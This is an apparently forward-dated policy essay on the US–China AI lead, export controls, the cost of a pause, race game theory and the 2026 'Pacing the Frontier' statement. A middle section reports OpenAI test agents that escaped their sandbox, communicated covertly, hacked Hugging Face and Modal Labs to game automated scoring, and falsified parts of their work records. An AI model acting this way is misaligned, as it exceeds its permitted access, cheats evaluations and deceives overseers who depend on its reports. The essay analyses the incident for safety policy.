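| Epoch AI | Best Chinese against best American | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
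| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American frontier | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight against best closed | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 against closed models | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro against closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

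Raschka's newest figure is a lag of 93 days, the time since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the level of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on his index. The best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterwards because nobody released a better open model. If the count stops at 23 October, when customers could first use K3.1 Pro, the lag is 52 days. A lag of this kind rises between releases and drops at the next one, so a single reading can mislead by a month or two.

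Scores can make the gap look even smaller, because a small difference in points can take a long time to make up. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its main index in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. In April, Stanford's AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7%. Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points between open and closed models in early 2026, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

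### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating software into another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Public test scores can be inflated because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and some questions end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* also found a longer lag on private benchmarks (8–10 months) than on public ones (4–6 months). CAISI is an American agency evaluating a Chinese competitor, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, so its eight-month estimate is harder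 to dismiss as bias.

A model can also be close behind at one task and far behind at another. K3 led a coding leaderboard in July, but a week later the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, and the American leaders got to 28.5. K3 could still do harm, since it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

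Comparing open models with closed ones is an imperfect way to compare China with America. SemiAnalysis describes Llama 2, which Meta trained in 2023, as the first open model to approach the frontier. Today the leading open models are Chinese. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro. But China's best model may not be open. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, observes that Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models proprietary. If so, comparisons based on open models will increasingly understate China's capabilities.

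Unreleased models could make the American lead larger than public releases suggest. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his chart earlier with private models. If American companies hold their best models back for *a* months before release and Chinese companies for *c* months, the true lead is the public lag plus *a* − *c*. With a public lag of three months, a five-month delay in America and a one-month delay in China, the true lead would be seven months. Outsiders do not know either delay. The true lead is what matters for a pause in training, because companies would stop with their best models, including unreleased ones.

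Benchmarks also miss part of what makes a model useful. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many people still pay for the most intelligent model because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Open models then do those tasks far more cheaply. A Chinese company can therefore be three months behind in test scores and much further behind in sales. A country, however, could have a weaker model and put it to more use. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, imagines an American GPT-7 that answers questions in a data centre while a Chinese GPT-6 runs factories and flies drones.

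Three months is a reasonable estimate of the American lead for December 2026, though readers who trust private tests more may prefer CAISI's estimate of eight months. CAISI's estimate predates both Kimi models, so the true lead could also be between three and eight months.

### Chips, smuggling and copying

America's main advantage is compute. Alexander estimated that this advantage was tenfold and thought it was worth one to two years of progress. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it struggles to make enough of the fast memory those chips need.

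If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, Chinese labs should be further behind than the measured three to eight months. Anthropic attributes the shorter lag to the labs' talented staff and to their getting around the controls by obtaining American chips and copying American models.

Some of the chips are smuggled into China. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there. Alexander cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. He blamed lobbying by chip companies and the small budget of the bureau that enforces the controls, which has about $50 million a year for chip enforcement.

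Chinese companies can also rent the chips legally. Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. American law controls the sale of these chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would extend the controls to remote use, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

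Also in January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider direct sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chip, but it is good enough that CAISI used it to run DeepSeek V4 Pro. The rules limit shipments to half the volume sold to American customers, and Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying. In the same think tank's projections, which Alexander cites, selling a newer chip that was under discussion in late 2025 would have reduced the American advantage in new compute to about twofold.

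Distillation lets a developer save on research as well as chips. The developer opens many accounts with an American company, often under false names, asks the company's model huge numbers of questions, and trains its own model to give similar answers. Its model gains abilities that the American company developed through expensive experiments. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, calls this "systematic industrial espionage". It also quotes a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that lets Chinese labs avoid building their own supply of training data.

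The Decoder suggested that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, might explain K3's poor results on cyberattacks. Distillation can pass on only the abilities that appear in those outputs, and public versions of American models have safeguards that block help with hacking. That would fit K3's excellent web design and mediocre exploits, though Moonshot may simply have worked less on exploits.

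Research also spreads through publication, which is easier and entirely legal. Alexander noted that most advances in either country quickly reach the other, through publication or theft, so clever methods give no one a lasting advantage. China's pace therefore depends partly on how much American companies reveal.

The American lead may soon grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. K3.1 Pro's results that autumn seem to conflict with that forecast, but a model reflects the chips and data its developer had months earlier, so the effects of a crackdown would appear in the next releases.

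### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic's paper describes two possible outcomes. In the first, Washington tightens the controls, stops smuggling and offshore use, and deters distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. American advances from that year reach China in 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules and to negotiate with Beijing about safety from a strong position. In the second, Washington leaves the gaps open or sells more chips. Chinese models stay a few months behind, and China makes up for the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Its cheaper models, running on older chips, win customers across poorer countries.

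By Raschka's measure, the second description already fitted December 2026. This is consistent with Anthropic's paper, which predicted this outcome if nothing changed. But the paper gives no probabilities, and it omits the middle case in which the US government does everything Anthropic asks and the gap still stays under a year.

Anthropic would gain commercially from these policies, but its safety argument still deserves attention. If Chinese labs are level or close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. With a long lead, American companies could slow down without falling behind, so anyone who wants them to slow down has a reason to support strict chip controls.

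### The case against export controls

The most common objection is that export controls push China to build its own chip industry, which would lose America both a customer and its leverage. Nvidia has an interest in this view because it wants to sell in China. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls and still cannot catch up. Alexander adds that China wants to make its own chips regardless and would use American ones in the meantime. Both replies are persuasive about the next few years but weaker about the 2030s, when Alexander thinks China may solve its chip shortage.

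Critics also argue that Chinese engineers learn to use chips more efficiently because they have fewer of them. Alexander answers that American researchers are already looking for efficiencies as hard as they can, and that apparent Chinese savings usually turn out to be mistakes in counting chips. Anthropic similarly argues that researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods, so the side with more chips should also find more efficiencies.

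A subtler worry is that too large a lead would alarm Beijing. Making chips at home might be China's fifth national priority now, but it might become the first if America pulled far ahead. Alexander dismissed this argument as too clever, and pointed out that anyone who wants a modest lead for this reason cannot also oppose safety rules on the grounds that they would shrink it.

The most awkward objection to the chip controls is that the best Chinese model is only about three months behind, even though Washington has restricted chip sales since 2022. Anthropic attributes the small gap to smuggling and distillation, but it would presumably have credited the controls if the gap were large. Because this reasoning could explain either result, the case for the controls needs other evidence. Some comes from Chinese executives, who complain about the chip shortage themselves. One at a large cloud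 company called the effect of getting controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Such comments suggest that the controls slow Chinese developers down, but they don't show by how many months.

### What a slowdown would cost

These figures make it possible to work out how much of the lead a slowdown would use up. Let *L* be the lead in months and *T* the length of the slowdown. Let *s* be the leader's speed during it and *r* the rival's, both as fractions of the normal pace. Then

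new lead = *L* − (*r* − *s*) × *T*.

If the American lead is eight months, as CAISI estimates, a complete six-month pause (*s* = 0) would reduce it to 8 − 6 = 2 months if China continued at its normal pace (*r* = 1), or to 8 − 3 = 5 months if China progressed at half that pace. If the US instead worked at half speed for a year while China continued at full speed, the lead would shrink by (1 − 0.5) × 12 = 6 months, which would also leave two months. The table gives the same calculations for Raschka's estimate of three months and for 18 months, the middle of the range Anthropic hopes for.

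| Slowdown | *L* = 3 | *L* = 8 | *L* = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month stop, China at full speed | 3 months behind | 2 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
| Six-month stop, China at half speed | Level | 5 months ahead | 15 months ahead |
| A year at half speed, China at full speed | 3 months behind | 2 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
| A year at half speed, China at half speed | 3 months ahead | 8 months ahead | 18 months ahead |

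So the second premise holds for a unilateral six-month stop if the lead is three months, but not if it is eight. A country with a three-month lead over a rival going at full speed can stop for three months, or go at half speed for six, before the rival overtakes it. In the last row, both countries slow down equally, so the lead does not change.

The rival's speed, *r*, is the most uncertain number in the formula. It should fall after the leader stops publishing better models, because the rival would soon have nothing stronger to distil and fewer new methods to borrow. It probably wouldn't fall at once, since a Chinese lab three months behind could keep learning from the American models already on sale until it drew level. If *r* were 1 until then and 0.5 afterwards, a six-month American pause would leave China a month and a half ahead, compared with three months if *r* stayed at 1. The formula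 is therefore more reliable for estimating how soon China would catch up than how far ahead it would get.

Other effects could raise *r*. The Chinese government might spend more if it saw a chance to take the lead, and frustrated American researchers might move abroad. Chipmakers would look for other buyers for the chips that American companies no longer needed, which is another reason why a pause would be riskier without export controls.

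American companies could also continue training at full speed but keep their best models private for longer. Then *s* would stay at 1 while *r* fell, and the lead would grow. But the companies would give up revenue, outsiders would know even less about what the models can do, and the most dangerous systems would be built just as soon.

Most safety rules would shorten the lead much less than a six-month pause would. Alexander started from the annual budgets of two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, METR (about $5 million) and Apollo Research (about $15 million). He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work and guessed that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, which would make testing 0.1% of the training cost. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the real figure about ten times higher, or 1%. He allowed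 another 1% for outside audits and technology that tracks where chips are.

If, as he assumes, a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, a 2% increase in cost shortens the lead by three to six days. His guess about GPT-6 could be far too high, in which case testing would be a larger share of the cost. If testing added 10%, the lead would shrink by between two weeks and a month, a noticeable part of a three-month lead. By the same conversion, letting chip sales reduce the compute advantage from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months.

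## The July 2026 statement by AI company employees, and why no company stops alone

If a company slows down alone, its lead shrinks for as long as its competitors keep going, just as a country's would. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies made this point publicly and asked the US government for help. A week earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken into another company.

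### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could attack software. It ran tens of thousands of copies as agents, which it meant to keep apart from each other in a closed test environment. Some got out and broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. The agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

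OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety, spend six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in late August, describes about 1,200 agents that found a way to write to each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat, rather than to steal the answers to the test, as early reports had said. They joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and some falsified small parts of their own work records.

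This was loss of control in one sense, because the agents pursued aims that OpenAI did not intend. It is less clear that people had lost the ability to stop them, since Hugging Face contained the attack and OpenAI later shut down the unreleased model. But nobody at OpenAI stopped the agents during the attack.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove confidential details. The researchers had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting decisions. These limits make the exact counts uncertain, but they are unlikely to have led METR to exaggerate. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging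 Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. That lesson suits his business, which depends on people sharing models openly.

### What the employees asked for

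The statement, "Pacing the Frontier", is a few sentences long. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

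The signatories did not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. They also did not specify the tools or say what evidence should lead governments to use them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the statement succeeded because it left these things out, so people could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether it was time to act.

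*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first evening, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison put the total at 1,324 in early August. The signatories include Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Nearly half the signatories worked at Anthropic. Andrew Trask, a researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's company, xAI, was conspicuously missing.

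Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Anthropic said its research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

The companies gave up very little by endorsing the statement, because a request for tools does not delay any product. A company that supports it also looks responsible while it keeps training. The signatures are better evidence of what the employees believe, because employees of AI companies often own shares in them and would lose money in a real slowdown. But the signatures are weak evidence of what the other 90% of Anthropic's staff believe, since they may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen the statement.

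Seventy signatories left comments, which show that they agreed on little beyond the request itself. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a careful plan to an improvised one. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a start-up, warned that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advanced.

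Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a halt, thought the statement's wording was far too mild. The signatories began by saying that a better future with AI is "not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or at least 90%. If they disagreed in the same way about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and engineers who began by praising better commutes would look bad. Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026), by contrast, treated the statement as support for a stronger measure. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, he called for mandatory rules and said that Anthropic's models, too, had escaped and hacked real organisations.

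### Why nobody wants to stop first

Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote in his comment that competition rewards whichever company or country moves fastest and accepts the most risk. A company that stops loses customers to rivals with better models, then the revenue that pays for its chips, and perhaps the researchers who want to work at the frontier. Its investors lose money too, and Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to hopes for AI. If the companies that keep going are less careful, the world may end up in more danger.

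An agreement among American companies would remove some of this pressure. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought it might be straightforward, although antitrust law makes that doubtful. He was more worried about China, and compared the situation to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists tested the bomb despite an early fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic made the same point, saying "We can't do this unless everyone does."

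A company can stop alone for a short time. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and it did so without waiting for a treaty or for Anthropic. Anthropic later adopted, also on its own, a rule of waiting 14 days before it uses a new model in research. A company can accept a delay of days or weeks when it has its own reason to stop, such as fixing a model that attacks its partners. The signatories' argument applies to a slowdown of many months, which would benefit everyone while one company bore the losses.

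Another weakness of promises to stop alone is that the company itself decides whether it has to keep them. OpenAI's safety policy commits it to pausing development if a model reaches the "critical" level of danger. Several outside experts told Fortune that the agents might have reached that level. When Nolan reported on the statement a week later, OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had.

### A race in numbers

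Axios called the companies' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma". In this example from game theory, two sides do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Whether an AI race fits that description depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

Two sides, which could be companies or countries, each choose to race or to slow down. If there is no catastrophe, each gets 50 points when both do the same. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if both race, 15% if one does and 5% if neither does. A catastrophe wipes out both sides' points and costs each of them a further *C*. With a chance of catastrophe *p* and a normal payoff *V*, a side can therefore expect

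(1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *C*.

| Illustration | Chance of catastrophe | Payoffs if *C* = 0 | Payoffs if *C* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 20% | 40 each | −20 each |
| One races, one slows | 15% | Racer 68, slower side 17 | Racer 23, slower side −28 |
| Both slow | 5% | 47.5 each | 32.5 each |

When *C* is 0, each side does better by racing, whether its rival slows (68 rather than 47.5) or races (40 rather than 17). Both therefore race and get 40 each, although they would get 47.5 each if both slowed. This remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as *C* is below 205.

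When *C* is 300, racing is still better if the rival races (−20 versus −28), but slowing is better if the rival slows (32.5 versus 23), so each side does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other. With *C* at 300, a side should slow down if it thinks the other is at least 46% likely to do the same. The game remains a stag hunt until *C* reaches 460, above which slowing is better even if the rival races.

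Three Americans who disagree only about AI risk, represented here by *C*, would therefore seem to disagree about China. Someone who sets *C* at 100 expects China to race whatever America does, and to cheat on any agreement that lacks penalties. Someone who sets it at 300 expects China to be nervous, but willing to slow down if it trusted America to do the same. Someone who sets it at 500 expects China to want to stop for its own sake.

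Disagreement about probability has the same effect. If all the chances in the table were a tenth as large, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma until *C* reached about 2,900. Expert estimates of the danger differ by far more than a factor of ten, so people considering the same rival can disagree about which game they are in. China's behaviour depends on China's own estimate. If Beijing put *C* at 100 and Washington put it at 300, China would race, and America's best reply would be to race too.

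Several signatories described a stag hunt without using the term. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, in America and at the labs see that the others also want to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps everyone know what the others think. Such knowledge can be enough to change what both sides do in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would race anyway.

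Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate "to survive", but that nobody is willing to stop alone. Both can be true, even with survival at stake, if one company among several can barely change the danger. Suppose all the others race and a single company's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 20% to 19%. Stopping alone is then worthwhile only if *C* is above about 2,400, instead of 460.

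The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use similar tables to argue that countries should not race. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a side that races alone gets 4 and the other side gets 0. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. Because racing makes disasters more likely, they lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the loser, so they lower the lone racer's payoff to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice.

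The adjusted table supports this only narrowly. Racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a nervous government would still race. But the table includes the extra risk of disaster only when both sides race. A lone racer can have an accident too, and if that risk lowers its payoff below 3, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does.

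### What each side knows about the other

In these tables, both sides are equally capable. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model in which they differ and may not know by how much. It works as follows:

1. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
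2. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI, so every precaution slows a team down.
3. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about the teams' capabilities raises it too. With two completely hostile teams and *μ* = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both.

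A team that knows nothing has an average chance of winning, and at this value of *μ* the small advantage from cutting safety isn't worth the danger. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it cuts precautions. If everyone can see the ranking, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses *s* = 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little, but knowing nothing is never less safe than either.

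This gives some support to the case for a long American lead, since a leader with a wide margin can be careful. It also suggests that public rankings have a drawback. American companies had a clearer reason to hurry when everyone could see that Kimi K3 was three months behind than if nobody had measured the gap.

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out much that matters in practice. It has one race with a single winner, the teams can't negotiate, and a losing team can't cause a disaster. An experiment with real people, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), supports part of the model. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and everyone's choices depended on what their opponent had done before. Participants in a game risk much less than a government does, but the result suggests that the country in second place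 may be more reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues studied what happens when teams learn how capable their rivals are, so their model doesn't show that inspections would be dangerous either. An inspector who confirmed only that a rival was keeping to an agreed limit would give each side a reason to be careful, as in the stag hunt. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

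### How bad a Chinese lead would be

The third premise of the argument that a pause would help China is that losing the lead would be worse than the danger a pause reduces. In the illustration, a side that falls behind gets 20 points instead of 50. Whether that difference is realistic depends on what a country could do with a lead.

Prasad and Welch's *AI Race*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk after the 2023 pause letter, made the case for competing. They argue that the first country to develop AI able to transform its economy could grow faster and pull further ahead every year. Wealth also matters in war. Germany and Japan began the Second World War with excellent weapons but lost to countries that could build far more of them. American car factories helped produce tanks and planes, and AI could move from civilian to military work even more easily.

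Prasad and Welch also think a short Chinese lead would be dangerous. Unlike a marathon, the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 had no finish, and each country felt vulnerable whenever it was behind. If China caught up with America but did not expect to stay level, Xi Jinping might see a last chance to attack Taiwan. They call this pressure "temporal claustrophobia", a phrase from the historian Nick Mulder.

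An American lead could create the same pressure. Prasad and Welch give the example of Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 because it expected its dependence on the country to grow. If China saw America pulling permanently ahead, it might also decide to act before it was too late. The argument is a good reason to avoid sudden changes in the balance, which either a long unilateral pause or a successful sprint might cause. Prasad and Welch also make an exception for overwhelming concerns about existential safety, which is the point that supporters of a pause dispute.

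The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, agree that there is no finish line but draw the opposite conclusion. If nobody can win for good, a temporary lead is worth much less than politicians assume. Knowledge of AI also spreads quickly. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining its methods, and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that America and its allies have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and chip-making machines for decades, but those technologies depend on factories and practical experience, which are much harder to copy than AI methods.

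They argue that a country could win such a race permanently only by conquering its rival, crippling it or threatening it with annihilation. Even very advanced AI might not protect the attacker from nuclear retaliation, since many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks. In business, customers can switch when another model becomes better or cheaper.

If they are right, being three months behind China for a while would be unpleasant but not disastrous. Their argument is weaker for a war over Taiwan, where a temporary advantage could have permanent results. They also acknowledge an exception, which is that an AI that can improve itself might turn a small lead into an enormous one. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, but the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" thought self-improvement might be close.

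Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a better answer to the exception. A country gets a decisive advantage from self-improving AI only if it keeps control of it, and very fast development makes that less likely. Rivals could also steal the model or sabotage the data centre before the leader finished. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing weakens safety work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and a test that reveals a danger is of little use to a company that feels unable to stop.

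These arguments leave open what a government should do if its rival is certain to race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic, partly because each side's decision affects the other's. Arbel and Tokson similarly warn that talk of a race can create one, since each country takes the other's investment as a threat and responds to it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how this could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seems worse.

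The third premise is strongest if AI stays under human control, because then it matters a great deal who gives the orders. A one-party state with far superior AI could watch its citizens more closely and coerce its neighbours. An American lead would be safer only if American institutions could restrain the president or company in charge. If people cannot control the AI, it hardly matters which country built it, and a ruling party determined to keep power has reason to fear it too. A pause mainly protects against loss of control, so people who think that unlikely see little benefit in pausing and great danger in a Chinese lead.

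In this illustration, the results depend heavily on how much a lead is worth. If Arbel and Tokson are right that leads are worth little, so that a lone racer gets 60 and the slower side 40, the prisoner's dilemma ends once *C* reaches 35, and above 120 each side does best to slow down even if the other races. If a Chinese lead would instead be a disaster, the slower side's payoff might fall from 20 to −100 while the lone racer still gets 80. At *C* = 300, slowing together would still be the best result for both sides, but each would have to be 92% sure that the other would slow down, instead of 46%. At that value of *C*, fear of a Chinese lead is a reason to demand much stronger proof before joining a slowdown, but it does not make racing better than a slowdown that both sides keep to.

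## The September 2026 split among chief executives over slowing down

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a request for tools that could slow AI down, but neither had asked for a slowdown. Dario Amodei asked for one on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By 16 September, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) had described a growing rift in the industry.

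Amodei had been moving towards stricter measures since the summer. In June he wanted the US government to require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Days before the September essay, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026).

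### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

The first of Amodei's two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that this acceleration, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which some of OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves so that the group would succeed. Amodei said that similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

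Each of the two reasons is weaker without the other. Companies can find and correct bad behaviour in their models if they have time, but faster progress gives them less. Ordinary safety work might keep pace if progress is not speeding up, and faster progress is less alarming if the agents' behaviour came from one badly designed test. Amodei's forecast of a far more damaging swarm within a year assumes both that capabilities will grow quickly and that the misbehaviour will persist.

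### Three steps

Amodei's first step is for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators from an outside body such as METR. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and METR began assessing the company that autumn.

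Evaluators let outsiders check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, though they do not slow development themselves. Comparing them to bank supervisors overstates their authority, because a bank supervisor works for the state and has legal powers, while METR needs the company's invitation. Amodei wanted governments to require other companies to accept evaluators too.

In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, and to work out how to verify compliance. The steps could happen in any order.

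He argued that companies could coordinate their pacing without losing commercial advantage or the American lead. He is right about commercial advantage if every American company slows equally, but whether America keeps its lead depends on China's speed. With a three-month lead and a year-long slowdown, America stays ahead only if China's pace exceeds its own by less than a quarter of the normal pace. If American companies worked at half speed, Chinese companies would have to work at less than three-quarters speed.

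The second step is therefore risky without the third step or strict chip controls. In November Amodei restated the third step as pursuing coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Keeping the controls protects the lead if talks fail, but it means asking Beijing to cooperate with a country that is deliberately holding back Chinese industry.

### How the other leaders replied

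The replies differed mostly over who should decide whether a model is safe enough. Some clearly reflected the companies' interests.

**Sam Altman** came closest to agreeing. In July he told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", a remark quoted by Fist and Khan. In September he told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, and he called for American regulation and an agreement between Washington and Beijing. He also said OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google. OpenAI favors pacing development without stopping it, which lets the company keep training the models it sells.

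OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen the safeguards. Delaying a launch protects the public from an unsafe product but does little to slow AI research, because the company can still use the model internally.

**Demis Hassabis** of Google DeepMind favoured a standards body funded by the industry. It could hire people who understand frontier models, at salaries that governments rarely match, and revise its tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. But it would depend on money from the companies it judges. American stockbrokers fund a regulator of this kind, FINRA, but brokers who deal with the public have to join, and a government agency supervises it. Without similar backing, a company that disliked an AI standard could leave. Google sells its Gemini models and rents out computing power, so it would be a major funder of the body and also a major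 subject of its rules.

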